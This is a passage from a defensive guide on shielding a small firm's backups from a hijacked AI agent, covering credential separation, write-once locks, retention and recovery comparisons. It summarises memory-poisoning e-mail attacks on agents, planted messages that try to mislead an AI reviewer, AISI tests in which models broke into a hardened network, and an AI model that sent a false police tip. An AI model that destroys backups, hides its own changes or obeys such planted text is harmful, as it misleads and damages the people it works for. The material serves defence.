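| Elsewhere in the same cloud account | A token that can delete there, or an administrator's key | Closure of the account |
| In a second account with its own login system | A credential for that account, or control of a higher-level account above both | A serious error by the provider |
| With a second provider | A credential for that provider, or a mailbox that can reset one | A serious error by that provider |
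| On a disconnected disk or tape | Somebody to connect it | Fire, theft or decay |

To keep backup servers' logins separate, ANSSI advises leaving the servers out of the firm's ordinary Windows domain and giving them local accounts or a directory used only for administration. It also advises letting only the backup servers connect to the backup storage.

Moving the copy to a second provider adds little protection against an agent that has found the credential for it. The example firm kept its weekly copy with another company, and the agent could still have reached it through a password reset. A second provider mainly protects against the first provider's own failures.

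No credential gives access to a disconnected disk, but somebody has to connect it, copy the data and put it away. If the example firm did this every Friday, it could lose a week of work, or about 14 GB of changes. Writing 40 GB at 100 MB per second takes about seven minutes, during which the disk is exposed. The firm should connect it to the backup machine rather than the developers' server, and alternate between two disks so that one is always disconnected.

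### Write-once backups or a second provider

Two vendors disagree about which kind of protection matters most, and each recommends the kind it sells. Snowflake, which sells a data platform, argues in *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) that recovery belongs in the platform itself. It offers write-once backups that no user, role or agent can alter or delete, including the account's administrator. Coisne, writing for Plakar, wants a copy in a separate credential domain, encrypted with the owner's keys and stored in a format that works anywhere. Coisne objects that cloud locks often sit in the same account that the attacker already controls.

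Snowflake agrees that ordinary backups in the same account, under the same roles, are not enough, because an agent needs broad permissions to do useful work. The vendors disagree mainly about whether a strong enough lock makes a separate account unnecessary.

A lock that even the administrator can't lift may protect a backup from a hijacked agent, because capturing the administrator's account doesn't help the agent delete it. Coisne's objection fails in that case, but it holds for locks that an administrator can override and for anything that happens to the account as a whole. A provider may freeze an account over a billing dispute or a fraud warning, leaving the owner unable to reach backups that are still intact. UniSuper lost its whole subscription through its provider's mistake. Coisne also mentions the 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, which a lock on a file wouldn't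 protect against.

A copy with another provider is no safer than one in the next folder if the agent finds a credential that can delete it. Locking the copy and storing it with a different provider therefore work best together. Neither post reports a test in which an agent tried to destroy the recommended backups.

### How far to trust a store that stays connected

A separate account or server may still be vulnerable to an agent that can break into it over a network. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The designers had not planted a route for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2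 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The simulated company in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) had the kind of separation that ANSSI recommends for backups. The corporate, management and research parts of its network each had a separate Active Directory forest, which is an independent Windows login system. The models started on a connected machine with no login to any of the forests. They had to recover the password hash of the research domain's administrator, which would give them control of that domain's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

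Some of the test conditions made the task easier. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no people or AI systems were defending the network. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Most importantly for backups, a mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and connect directly to protected services. Separate logins did not stop these models once they could reach the login servers, but the test doesn't show whether a correctly configured firewall would have. AISI plans to isolate the network better and test starting positions inside and outside it.

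The result could be an underestimate, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might help the models. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He also expected openly downloadable models to reach similar ability during 2027. Attackers could run those models on their own computers, where no provider could monitor them.

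The network had no cloud identity provider, so the result applies most directly to a firm that runs its own backup server. If an agent becomes administrator of that server, it can delete the backup files from the disk, even if the backup program blocks deletion. The separation between accounts on a shared cloud depends on how the cloud is configured. In other work, AISI described a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user of a cloud platform reach other users' data through five linked steps. A frontier model found the route for under £150.

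If a hijacked agent at the example firm began a median-length attack at 9 a.m. on Monday, it would finish at about 12:24 a.m. on Tuesday, before the backup machine's 4 a.m. check. To catch the attack in progress, the firm would need alerts on failed logins and unusual connections, and someone to respond to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh's caution that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

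A separate, connected store still protects well against mistakes and against agents that only use the credentials they find. The owner also needs a lock that no login can remove, or a disconnected copy, to protect against an agent that can break into hardened systems. ANSSI considers offline copies more robust than online write-once storage, but accepts combining frequent write-once backups with less frequent offline ones as a compromise.

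### What happens when somebody asks to delete

The NCSC's first principle is that backups should be resilient to destructive actions, including editing, overwriting and deletion. Storage services protect backups from these actions in several ways, which differ in who can still destroy a copy immediately.

| Control | What the service does with a request to delete | Who can still destroy the copy immediately |
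|---|---|---|
| Append-only service | Refuses it | Whoever administers the service or the server it runs on |
| Time lock with an override | Refuses it until a set date, unless the requester has a special permission | Anyone with that permission |
| Time lock without an override | Refuses it until a set date | Nobody, short of closing the whole account |
| Soft delete | Hides the copy and destroys it later | Nobody, if customer accounts can't empty the hidden area |
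| Delayed delete | Leaves the copy in place until a waiting period ends | Nobody, if customer accounts can't shorten the wait |
| Out-of-band deletion only | Refuses it from every customer account | Whoever can pass the provider's separate check |

An append-only service lets a client add new data but not delete or overwrite existing data. Few standard storage services offer this mode, according to rustic's *Security considerations in append-only mode*. The mode restricts only the clients, because the separate machine that removes old backups still needs full access.

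Programs use the term "append-only" differently. In Borg 1.1, a client could send a deletion to an append-only store, which recorded it without removing the data. The deletion became permanent when a trusted machine with full access next cleaned up the store, so an owner who didn't check for an attacker's deletions first would lose the data. Beermann (2018), in *questions about append-only mode repository*, a reply on Borg's mailing list, called the mode "a misfeature" and thought it useful only with extra tools that lock out untrusted clients during maintenance and compare the archives with what should be there.

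A time lock protects a stored file until a set date. Amazon S3's version, Object Lock, has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can delete a locked file or change its lock if their request includes a particular header. AWS notes that its web console adds this header by default, so the header doesn't stop an agent working in a browser under an administrator's login. In compliance mode, AWS says, no one can delete the locked version or shorten its lock, not even the root user, the account's most powerful login. KodeKloud's training notes, *Amazon Simple Storage Service (Amazon S3)*, list deleting the entire AWS account as the only way around it.

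Compliance mode is the better choice for exports, but the owner can't shorten a retention period set by mistake. If somebody types ten years instead of ten weeks, the firm pays for ten years of storage. AWS suggests testing a retention period in governance mode first.

Soft delete and delayed delete both give the owner time to stop or reverse a deletion, as Railway's 48-hour delay does. With soft delete, the backup disappears from the list immediately, so someone who checks the list may notice. With delayed delete, the backup stays visible and usable until the waiting period ends, so the owner depends on an alert to find out. The NCSC considers a delay effective only if the alert will arrive even when the customer's systems are compromised. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday evening ends before anyone returns to work on Monday.

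The last control in the table, out-of-band deletion, restricts even the accounts of security scanners and monitoring tools, which an agent might take over. Its protection depends on how well the provider checks a caller's identity, since an employee who accepts a name and account number as proof could be fooled.

An attacker may also weaken a control, such as the retention period, before exploiting it. Shortening retention from 90 days to one has much the same effect as deleting 89 days of exports, but it may look like an ordinary change of settings. The NCSC's fifth principle calls for alerts on significant changes and attempts at privileged actions, such as mass deletion requests and changes to retention periods or administrators' details. The service should send the alert even if the attempt fails, because a refused deletion may be the first sign that the agent's account has been compromised.

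The NCSC suggests that smaller organisations send alerts by automated e-mail to a monitored group mailbox. The example firm's agent can open the shared mailbox, so these alerts should go by phone, like those for missing exports. The NCSC also recommends requiring extra authorisation for significant changes, and an agent should not be able to give that authorisation.

### Storage that does not trust its own computer

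*Self-Securing Storage*, a 2000 paper by Strunk, Goodson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, described most of these ideas together. An intruder can take over an administrator's account or the operating system, which puts everything the operating system controls at risk, including the disks. The researchers therefore moved the protection into the storage device, which runs its own small program and treats every request from its host computer as possibly hostile.

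The host reads and writes files as usual. Whenever it changes or deletes something, the device keeps the previous version for a guaranteed time, called the detection window. If the owner notices the damage within that window, the old version is still available. The device also logs every request, with the user and machine it came from, and the host can read this log but not write to it. Shortening the window or erasing old versions requires separate access, such as a physical switch on the device or a well-protected key.

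The device keeps a version for every change because the host can't be relied on to identify which changes matter. Hourly snapshots would miss a hacking tool that an intruder installed at 2:10 and removed at 2:40. If the intruder destroyed legitimate work saved since the last snapshot, that work would be lost too.

The researchers built a working version, S4, and found that it performed about as well as ordinary file servers. They put the basic performance overhead of the protection at less than 13%, compared with similar systems that give no such guarantee. Logging requests slowed two realistic workloads by 1% to 3%. Removing expired versions added more overhead, which they estimated at about 10% in an example where live data filled 60% of the disk and old versions another 20%.

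Most owners can't buy a disk that works this way, but they can approximate it in cloud storage by turning on versioning and time locks. The S4 device records every change to the live files, whereas cloud storage holds only what the firm uploads, so a nightly export misses anything that appears and disappears between two exports.

### How long the space lasts

An agent that can't delete old versions may still be able to force them out by filling the storage. Strunk and colleagues considered three ways a device could respond when its space for old versions is full, and found a flaw in each. If it removes the oldest versions, an intruder can destroy them by writing junk. If it stops keeping new versions, the older data survives, but the owner can no longer tell the intruder's later changes from legitimate ones. If it refuses further changes, nobody can save new work.

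The researchers' own solution was to keep the space from filling up. The device would look for signs of abuse and slow down the machine responsible, giving a person time to step in. They admitted that only experience would show how well this worked.

For a store that holds one full copy and each day's changes, an owner can calculate the detection window in days:

window = (capacity − base copy) ÷ daily change

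With 500 GB of storage, the example firm can keep (500 − 40) ÷ 2 = 230 days of versions. If a hijacked agent adds 100 GB of random data a day, that window shrinks to (500 − 40) ÷ 102, or about 4.5 days. If the store deletes its oldest versions when full, an agent that starts on a Friday evening could push out all the versions from before the attack by Wednesday.

The formula doesn't apply to a firm that uploads a complete encrypted export every night, because the exports share no data. The same 500 GB would hold only 12 exports of 40 GB, or 50 if each compressed to 10 GB.

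How long to keep exports depends on how long damage can go unnoticed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, describes two recent delays. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach there. Neither case involved deleted data, which people tend to notice sooner. But changes an agent makes to records could plausibly go unnoticed for as long, and 50 nightly exports would not reach back far enough.

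Limiting uploads protects the window better than adding disk space does. If the store of daily changes accepted at most 5 GB a day from the developers' server, the window could not fall below 92 days, however much junk the agent sent. The agent could use up the allowance and block the genuine backup, but the missing backup would set off an alarm. A person would also have to raise the limit for an unusually busy day, using an account the agent doesn't have.

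Cloud storage rarely fills up, so the limit is usually cost. Under a 90-day lock without an override, 100 GB of junk a day would build up to 9,000 GB, and the firm would have to pay for all of it until the locks expired. The firm needs an upload limit here too, or at least a spending alert.

### Retention rules that discard the wrong copies

The NCSC's third principle is that a customer should be able to restore an earlier version even if later ones are corrupted. The NCSC suggests flexible schedules, such as keeping daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year. At 10 GB each, the example firm's 30 daily and 12 monthly exports would total 420 GB and fit on the 500 GB disk.

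Such a schedule needs a rule for choosing which backups to keep. An attacker can exploit that rule by adding backups with false dates, so that the real ones are deleted instead. Restic's documentation gives an example with three empty weekly backups.

*Security suggestion for append-only servers*, a discussion on restic's forum, describes a more damaging case. A client makes a backup every hour, and the clean-up keeps the newest from each of the last 30 days. A hijacked client adds one worthless backup for each of those days, dated one minute after that day's last genuine backup. At the next clean-up, the owner's trusted machine deletes every genuine backup and keeps the 30 worthless ones. The append-only service works correctly throughout, because the attacker only adds files.

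The documentation's remedy of also keeping every backup from a fixed period helps only partly. In the forum example, adding a three-day period would save the genuine backups from the last three days, but the clean-up would still delete those from the other 27. The owner would also have to store 72 hourly backups at all times. The protection also expires. In an example from rustic, an owner keeps everything for seven days but runs the clean-up eight days after the last good backup, when the rule no longer protects any good backup.

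A participant proposed that the server refuse any backup dated more than an hour in the past. Someone replied that the server can't decrypt the backups, so it can't check their dates. Using the arrival times recorded by the storage system might solve this, but nobody in the discussion had built it.

The example firm can avoid most of the problem, because it makes one export a night and its backup machine already records arrival times. If it stored only the daily changes, it could keep everything for 90 days in 220 GB. If it uploads full exports and also wants monthly copies, it should set each export's retention period on arrival. The backup machine could lock the first export of each month for a year and the others for 90 days. No later rule would then have to compare dates, and a faulty clean-up couldn't remove an export before its lock expired.

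Even then, all the good exports will eventually reach the end of their locks if nobody notices the damage. Once a lock expires, the clean-up can delete the file. The clean-up should keep the newest export that has passed a test restore until a newer one passes. It should also stop and alert a person if it is about to delete more files than usual. On a nightly schedule, one export arrives and about one expires each day, so a list of 30 to delete suggests a problem. These checks would catch empty or unreadable exports, but not one that loads normally and contains false records.

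### When the law requires deletion

Storage that nobody can delete from may hold data its owner is legally required to delete. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. The article doesn't mention backups.

Suppose a customer asks the example firm on 1 June to erase their data, and the firm removes it from the live database that afternoon. The export made at 2 a.m. that day still contains it. With a 90-day lock, the firm can't delete that export until 30 August. If the firm locks the first export of each month for a year, the customer's data will stay in storage until the following June.

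To remove one customer's data from exports that are each encrypted as a single file, the firm would have to download, decrypt, edit, re-encrypt and upload every export, which would expose the recovery key to frequent use. It would also need permission to delete the originals, and an agent that obtained that permission could destroy them all.

For most small firms, the practical approach is to keep the lock fairly short and maintain a list of erasures. The list records customer numbers rather than names, and after any restore a person repeats the erasures before anyone uses the system. Each entry can be removed once the last export containing that customer has expired. The agent must not have access to the list, because if it added 5,000 genuine customers, the firm could delete them during its own recovery. Whether a regulator will accept the delay depends on the data and the reason for keeping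 it, so the firm should get legal advice before turning on a lock it can't shorten.

The firm could also allow an override, so that it can delete a whole export early if a court orders it. Strunk and colleagues gave their device a command to erase old versions, protected by the same physical switch or key as its other dangerous commands. Governance mode offers something similar in the cloud, as long as only a person holds the special permission. But anyone who steals that permission can delete the other exports too.

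The firm could instead encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy that key on request. ANSSI lists deleting encryption keys among the ways to erase backup media before disposal, and the same method would make one customer's records unreadable in every locked export at once. At 32 bytes each, 100,000 keys take up only 3.2 MB. But the firm needs backups of the keys too, and the erasure isn't complete until those backups expire. If they last 30 days and an agent destroys all the keys, the firm has 30 days to notice, however long the exports are locked. After that, a year of locked exports is unreadable.

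## Comparing copies after a suspected compromise

Suppose someone at the example firm discovers that the coding agent has been opening files unrelated to its work. Nothing seems to be missing, but the firm doesn't know whether the agent changed anything. The logs on the developers' server may be unreliable, because the agent could have edited them. The firm can instead compare its current systems with an export from before the suspicious activity and list every difference, since the agent could not edit the exports in the second account.

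### A baseline the intruder cannot edit

Administrators made such comparisons long before AI agents existed. In November 1992, Purdue University researchers Kim and Spafford released Tripwire, a free program that checks a computer's files for changes. In *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (1993), they explain that they wrote it after repeated break-ins in which administrators struggled to find all the back doors the intruders had left.

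Tripwire first records a baseline of each file's hash and other details, such as its owner and size. Later, it repeats the calculation and reports every added, deleted or changed file. Like a manifest, the baseline must be out of the intruder's reach, and Kim and Spafford advise keeping it on read-only media or on a server with strictly controlled logins.

AIDE, the file checker used in the recovery experiment, works in much the same way. *The AIDE manual*, by Lehti, Haber and colleagues, advises making the baseline before a new machine first joins a network. It also recommends keeping the settings file off the machine, because the file lists the folders AIDE ignores, where an intruder could hide files. Even a narrow exception can be risky, since a rule that skips old logs with names such as "messages.1" would also skip a folder called "messages.9" full of an intruder's tools.

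A full copy makes a better baseline than a list of hashes because, as Kim and Spafford note, a hash shows only that a file has changed, while a copy lets the administrator see exactly what changed. They chose hashes because copying every file could double the disk space needed. The example firm already stores full copies, so it can use hashes to find which files differ and then compare the copies to see what changed.

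Baselines go out of date as ordinary changes pile up, which the AIDE manual calls drift. Both programs' documentation warns against replacing the baseline automatically. The example firm could easily make this mistake by always comparing each export with the previous night's. If the agent planted something on Monday, Tuesday's export would contain it, so Wednesday's comparison would not show it as a change. The firm should keep one human-reviewed export as its baseline and have a person choose each replacement.

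### Preserving the evidence and opening it safely

The comparison has six steps:

1. Preserve the present state. Using a login that the agent doesn't have, pause the server from the cloud account and copy its disk from beneath, along with its memory if the service allows it. Store the copy in the second account with a hash. Suspend the clean-up of old exports so that none disappears during the investigation.
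2. Choose an export from before the suspicious activity, and download both copies to a clean machine, meaning a computer that the suspected agent has never been able to control.
3. Check the hash of each copy against the record in the second account. Decrypt the export and check its contents against the detailed manifest inside.
4. List every item that is new, missing or different.
5. Explain each difference from records that the agent could not reach.
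6. Investigate whatever remains unexplained.

Investigators should avoid logging in to the suspect machine, even to look around. *Storage-based Intrusion Detection* (Pennington, Strunk and colleagues, 2003) describes a real compromised system on which the intruder had edited the administrator's login script so that it would erase the related log entries when the administrator logged in to investigate.

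The machine's own tools may also produce false results. An intruder can replace the program that lists files with one that leaves some out. Pennington and colleagues found intrusion tools that altered the kernel itself. The altered kernel supplied the original file when a checker such as Tripwire read a program, but started the intruder's version when someone ran it. Reading the copied disk on a clean machine avoids both tricks because that machine uses its own kernel and tools.

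Loading a database dump can run code, so it is safer to read the rows from the dump file as text. If the comparison needs working databases, each copy should run in its own disposable virtual machine with no network connection. Otherwise, code in the suspect copy might alter the good one.

### Finding the differences

A comparison program treats each copy as a table that maps each item's name to a hash of the item's contents and any attributes that matter, such as its permissions.

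```
compare(old, new):
    added   = names in new that are not in old
    removed = names in old that are not in new
    changed = names in both where old[name] ≠ new[name]
    return added, removed, changed
```

If someone renames a file, the old name appears under "removed" and the new one under "added". The program can recognise most renamed files by looking for the same content hash in both lists.

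As with the manifest, an ordinary checksum is not enough. Kim and Spafford reported that a workstation of the time could produce a false match for a 16-bit checksum in 0.42 seconds and for a 32-bit one in four hours. Three of the intruders' tools that Pennington and colleagues examined replaced system programs with altered ones of the same size and checksum, but the replacements could not match a strong hash.

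If little has changed between two copies, a program can skip most hash comparisons by using a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. Each folder has a hash calculated from the names and hashes of everything directly inside it, so a change to one file also changes the hash of every folder above it. The comparison starts at the top folder. If a folder has the same hash in both copies, its contents are identical and the program skips them. If the hashes differ, the program opens the folder and repeats the test on each item.

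The same method works for database rows if the program groups them into blocks by ranges of customer numbers or other keys. Grouping by position works badly because one new row near the start would shift every row after it and change almost every block. Suppose a table has 1,048,576 rows and each branch of the tree splits in two. If one row has changed, the program compares the two roots and then two branches at each of 20 levels, which takes 41 comparisons instead of more than a million.

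The saving is smaller when changes are scattered, because the comparison can't skip a branch with even one changed row. Building each tree also requires reading all the data in that copy once, so the method is most useful when the firm compares one copy with several others. The clean machine should build the trees itself, because a compromised server could have supplied false hashes with its later exports.

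### Files, rows and instructions

The firm needs to compare its data at three levels.

| Level | What identifies an item | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Folder and file name | Contents, owner, permissions, and where any links lead |
| Database | Table and primary key | Each row, plus the schema, triggers, accounts and grants |
| Material that steers later behaviour | The setting, job or memory entry | Every word |

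Permissions matter at the first level because an attacker can disable a file without editing it, and a comparison of contents alone would find no difference. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026), which reports the recovery experiment, includes this among its attacks. If an attacker removes an agent's permission to read its own rules, some agents treat the file as missing and carry on without it.

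The firm's exports don't include the operating system's programs, so the clean machine can compare those programs on the copied disk with a fresh installation of the same version.

At the second level, the program matches rows by primary key, the value that uniquely identifies each row, such as a customer number. It then compares a hash of the other columns, so row order doesn't matter. If a table has no primary key, the program can count how often each complete row occurs in each copy. Leaving out columns that change constantly, such as the time of a customer's last login, shortens the list of differences. But an attacker could hide data in a column that nobody compares, just as in a folder that AIDE ignores.

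A database contains a schema, which defines its tables and columns, as well as rows of data. A single schema change can make many rows appear to be lost. In a scenario from NCCoE, a US government cybersecurity centre, a badly written script moves an important table to an unknown location. Comparing rows would show every row in that table as missing, while comparing schemas could reveal that the table had moved.

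Triggers are instructions that the database runs whenever certain data changes. A hostile trigger could put back a false bank account number each time an employee corrected it. Accounts and their permissions, called grants, determine who can get back in later. The firm exports them separately, so it must also compare them separately. An extra administrator account can survive a restore, as one did in Kaya and colleagues' tests.

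The third level covers agent state, scheduled jobs, build settings and access rules. These are also files or rows, but they deserve their own review because they affect what the system does after a restore. Suppose the comparison finds 8,000 altered prices and one new scheduled job, which runs a script at 1 a.m. that cuts the prices. If the firm restores the prices but misses the job, the prices will be wrong again the next morning.

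Real attacks have relied on changes this small. Pennington and colleagues recall a hacking contest at the 2002 DEF CON conference, where attackers edited one field in a computer's password file so that logging in as an administrator halted the machine. Administrators who noticed the intrusion and tried to take control shut down their own systems. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Claude Code that meant a single project setting could send all the agent's traffic, including its access tokens, to an attacker.

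An agent's memory can also change without its owner noticing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, sent agents a single e-mail written to plant a false memory. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the memory, didn't reveal this in its reply and later acted on it. Of 56 attacks, 49 succeeded against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 40 succeeded against a Claude-based agent. The owner would have seen an ordinary reply about the day's e-mail, but comparing the memory files with an earlier copy would have shown the new entry.

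Finding one such entry doesn't mean the review is finished. Researchers at Cisco altered Claude Code's memory and global settings, and the poisoned agent advised storing secret keys in shared source code. They also added a line to the user's shell settings that turned the memory feature back on whenever the user started the agent, so switching it off after finding the false memories would not have kept it off. Anthropic has since reduced the authority Claude Code gives to memory files. Li and colleagues warn that removing a malicious add-on doesn't remove what it wrote to memory and configuration files.

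A person should therefore review the third level first and read every difference in it, which is usually feasible because the list is short. Sorting by size would be a mistake because Chen and colleagues' attacks include edits of four bytes or fewer, enough to change a setting from "true" to "false".

### Explaining the differences

After data is damaged, investigators need to know what changed, when, who changed it, what effect the change had and what else happened at the time. Help Net Security's *NIST guide to help orgs recover from ransomware, other data integrity attacks* lists these as aims of guidance from the US standards agency. Comparing copies shows only what changed. The firm needs other records for the rest, and those records help only if the agent could not have written them.

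| Difference | Independent record that could explain it |
|---|---|
| New or changed orders | The payment company's data, which the backup machine collects itself |
| New bank details for a supplier | A call to the supplier, using a number from an old paper contract |
| New database account or wider access | A written approval in a system the agent can't edit |
| New scheduled job or build setting | A phone conversation with the developer who is supposed to have added it |
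| Changed cloud permission | The provider's activity log, if the second account holds a copy |

The agent could have written any comment beside the change, or any Git commit message under a developer's name, so neither is an independent explanation.

Most of the comparison has to be automatic. If the firm's database rows average 1 KB, 2 GB of daily changes is about two million rows. A person spending ten seconds on each row would need more than 5,500 hours to check one day's changes. If a program matched 99.9% of the rows with payments and other outside records, a person could check the remaining 2,000 in under six hours.

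The firm can shorten the list further by recording planned changes in advance. Pennington and colleagues suggest registering an update in the administrator's console before installing it. The console can then read the new files, confirm that they are exactly what the administrator intended, and suppress the alert. If a developer announces a new version of a billing script, a different file with the same name should still raise an alert.

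An unexplained difference may still have an innocent cause. Kim and Spafford heard from sites where Tripwire had detected intruders, but also from sites where it had revealed colleagues' unannounced changes and, in one case, a failing disk. Investigators can look for other differences that involve the same account, file or time of day, and search older exports to find when the change first appeared.

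### Dating the damage

If a change stays in place once made, the firm can date it by binary search instead of inspecting every export. Each check halves the range of possible dates.

Suppose the firm has 14 nightly exports, numbered from oldest to newest, and finds a false bank account number in the live database. The false number could have first appeared in any of the 14 exports or only after the last one, which makes 15 possibilities. The firm checks export 8 and finds the correct number, so the change came later. It then checks export 12 and export 10, and both contain the false number. Export 9 has the correct one, so export 10 is the first bad export. Four checks are always enough, because they reduce the possibilities to at most eight, then four, then two, then one.

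At 40 GB per export and 100 megabits per second, downloading four exports takes about three and a half hours, compared with almost twelve and a half for all 14. With 90 exports, the firm would need at most seven checks.

The search places the change within the 24 hours between two exports. If the firm keeps a continuous log archive, it can identify the particular transaction. This dates only one change, though, and the intruder may have arrived much earlier.

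Binary search can miss a change that is later reversed. Suppose the false number was in exports 5 to 7, the agent then restored the correct one, and the firm learns of the change from a supplier who is missing a payment. The firm checks exports 8, 12 and 14, finds all three correct and wrongly concludes that no export ever contained the false number. An agent that knows the schedule could also keep the false number out of every export by restoring the correct one just before 2 a.m. each night and changing it again afterwards.

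Chen and colleagues describe, but didn't test, "slow-drip" attacks, which spread many small writes over a long period. If an agent altered a different supplier's details each night for two weeks, a search for one of those changes would give the correct date for that change but not for the first one. The firm could repeat the search for every altered supplier it knows about, but to find the others it would have to compare each export with the next, which takes 13 comparisons for 14 exports. Those comparisons would also reveal the false number in exports 5 to 7.

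### Watching changes as they happen

Catching changes that are made and undone between two exports requires a monitor that checks every write and that the intruder cannot switch off. Pennington and colleagues built one into a file server, a separate machine that stores other computers' files. The server ran the self-securing storage software S4, so even an intruder with full control of a client computer could not disable the monitor. Administrators set the rules and received alerts at the server's own console.

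The researchers described four kinds of warning sign. The simplest was a change to a file that should stay the same between upgrades, such as a system program. Another was an unusual pattern of changes, such as an edit to the middle of a log that programs should only add to. The server could also check that an important file still followed its rules, for example that every login in the password file started an approved shell. The fourth kind was suspicious content, such as a known virus or a folder with a name designed to hide it.

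They then examined 18 publicly available intrusion tools, 16 of them rootkits (tools that hide an intruder's presence) and two of them worms. Their rules would have exposed 15 immediately. All 15 changed at least one watched system file, and seven also erased log entries. The other three changed only the running kernel in memory, so a reboot would remove them. To make them survive a reboot, an intruder would have to change a stored file and risk triggering an alert.

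The monitoring added little overhead. It slowed the standard benchmarks by 0.03% to 1.3%, and the worst-affected single operations, such as deleting a file, by 3.3%. A set of 4,730 rules used only 152 KB of memory.

How often false alarms occurred depended on the rule. Over two months on one desktop computer, the watched files changed mainly because a central server replaced the list of users every night and administrators installed upgrades. A user edited a watched configuration file only once. By contrast, a rule against setting a file's date back produced many false alarms, because programs that unpack archives routinely do this. None of the 18 tools set a file's date back, so the researchers suggested leaving the rule out.

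Their results come from tools that made little effort to avoid this kind of monitor. The paper also describes a stealthier method, in which the intruder leaves the original programs alone and stores replacements in a folder that nobody watches. The server also cannot distinguish a legitimate user from an impostor with the same permissions, so it would probably raise false alarms about an agent's memory, as AIDE did in the recovery experiment. At the example firm, such rules would work best for scheduled jobs, build settings and access rules, which change rarely and usually for a reason somebody can confirm.

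Pennington and colleagues suggested that a hypervisor could do the same job for virtual machines. Few small firms could build this themselves, but the third level is small enough that they could export it every ten minutes and the rest less often. An agent could still make and undo a change between exports, but it would have only ten minutes to do so, compared with about a day between nightly exports.

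### What a comparison cannot reveal

A comparison can find only changes made after the older copy. If the tampering is older than the oldest export, both copies contain it and the comparison shows no difference. According to Kutscher, the median time between an intrusion and its discovery was 14 days in the incidents Mandiant investigated in 2025. A victim with only 14 nightly exports would therefore have had no copy from before the intrusion in roughly half of those incidents. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers who had obtained jobs under false identities. These figures cover intrusions in general, and nobody has published comparable ones for hijacked agents.

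The records that explain the changes may be deleted before the exports are. Intruders using a back door called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, but many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. If the example firm kept monthly exports for a year, it might find a suspicious account in an export from eight months ago and have no log to show who created it.

Comparing copies won't reveal harm that leaves the stored data unchanged, such as an agent sending the customer database to a stranger. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Mitiga in which a malicious add-on copied a whole codebase in four exchanges with the user and left the audit log empty. They also note that a program can read passwords from its environment, the settings it receives when it starts, without opening a file. A firm whose copies match should therefore still treat every credential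 the agent could read as stolen.

The comparison also misses malicious code that exists only in memory, including the three tools that Pennington and colleagues' rules would have missed. BRICKSTORM runs in memory on network appliances, whose limited storage often leaves investigators little to examine. A copy of the server's memory might help with the server, but not with a router that nobody copied.

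The data under review can mislead whoever reads the report. *CVE-2025-54389* (von Haugwitz, 2025) describes a flaw in AIDE that let an intruder hide a new file by putting control characters in its name. When AIDE printed the name on a terminal, the characters moved the cursor up a line, so the next file's name replaced the hidden file's name on screen. In the published example, the summary counted three new entries but the list showed only two. Version 0.19.2 fixes the flaw. With other tools, it is still sensible to save the report to a file, open it in a program that displays control characters and check that the list matches the count.

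### Help from a different AI system

A firm with 2,000 unexplained differences may want a language model to help sort them. It should not use the suspected agent, or anything that loads that agent's memory. A separate model would not be reviewing its own work, but hidden text can mislead it too. An intruder who expects such a review could write a message to AI systems in a customer's record, claiming that the surrounding changes are approved.

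Using a different company's model may not prevent this. Zhang and colleagues developed their e-mails against a stand-in agent, without access to the intended targets, and the attack also worked on several models and three agent programs. They tested whether agents would store false memories, not whether models would overlook suspicious changes, but both tasks require a model to read hostile text without obeying it.

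Automated judgement is also unreliable when nobody is trying to deceive it. Roy and Basu (2026), in *MemSentry*, tested programs that classify proposed changes to an agent's memory as safe, dangerous or in need of human review. The best was right 91.7% of the time. The programs had trouble with sentences that look alike but have opposite effects, such as "stop ignoring alerts from server 8" and "start ignoring alerts from server 8". They all stopped every outside attack, but only because a fixed rule blocked everything from unverified outside sources. That rule would not help here, since the suspect changes came through the agent's own authorised account.

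The firm can still use a model to help if it limits what the model can do. The model should receive a read-only copy of the differences and have no credentials, tools or network connection. If it runs on the firm's own clean machine, no customer data leaves the building, and hidden text can't make the model send any. An ordinary comparison program should produce the list of differences. The model can add comments and move items up the list, but it must not be able to remove any.

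A person then checks each finding against the original data. The person also needs to check some of the changes the model labelled harmless, because a misled model would label harmful changes that way. If 100 of these chosen at random all prove harmless, the firm can be about 95% confident that no more than 3% of the group are harmful. In a group of 2,000, that could still leave about 60 harmful changes. Sampling is a reasonable way to check altered prices, but a person should read every change to the agent's instructions, scheduled jobs and access rules.

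## Choosing a restore point and restoring

Suppose the example firm's comparison finds a false bank account number that first appears in export 10 of 14. The cloud provider's activity log also shows unusual requests from the agent's token, starting a few hours after export 6. The agent could have made other harmful changes since then, so export 6 is the newest one the firm has good reason to trust. It is now 5 p.m., 15 hours after export 14.

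### A recent copy or a clean one

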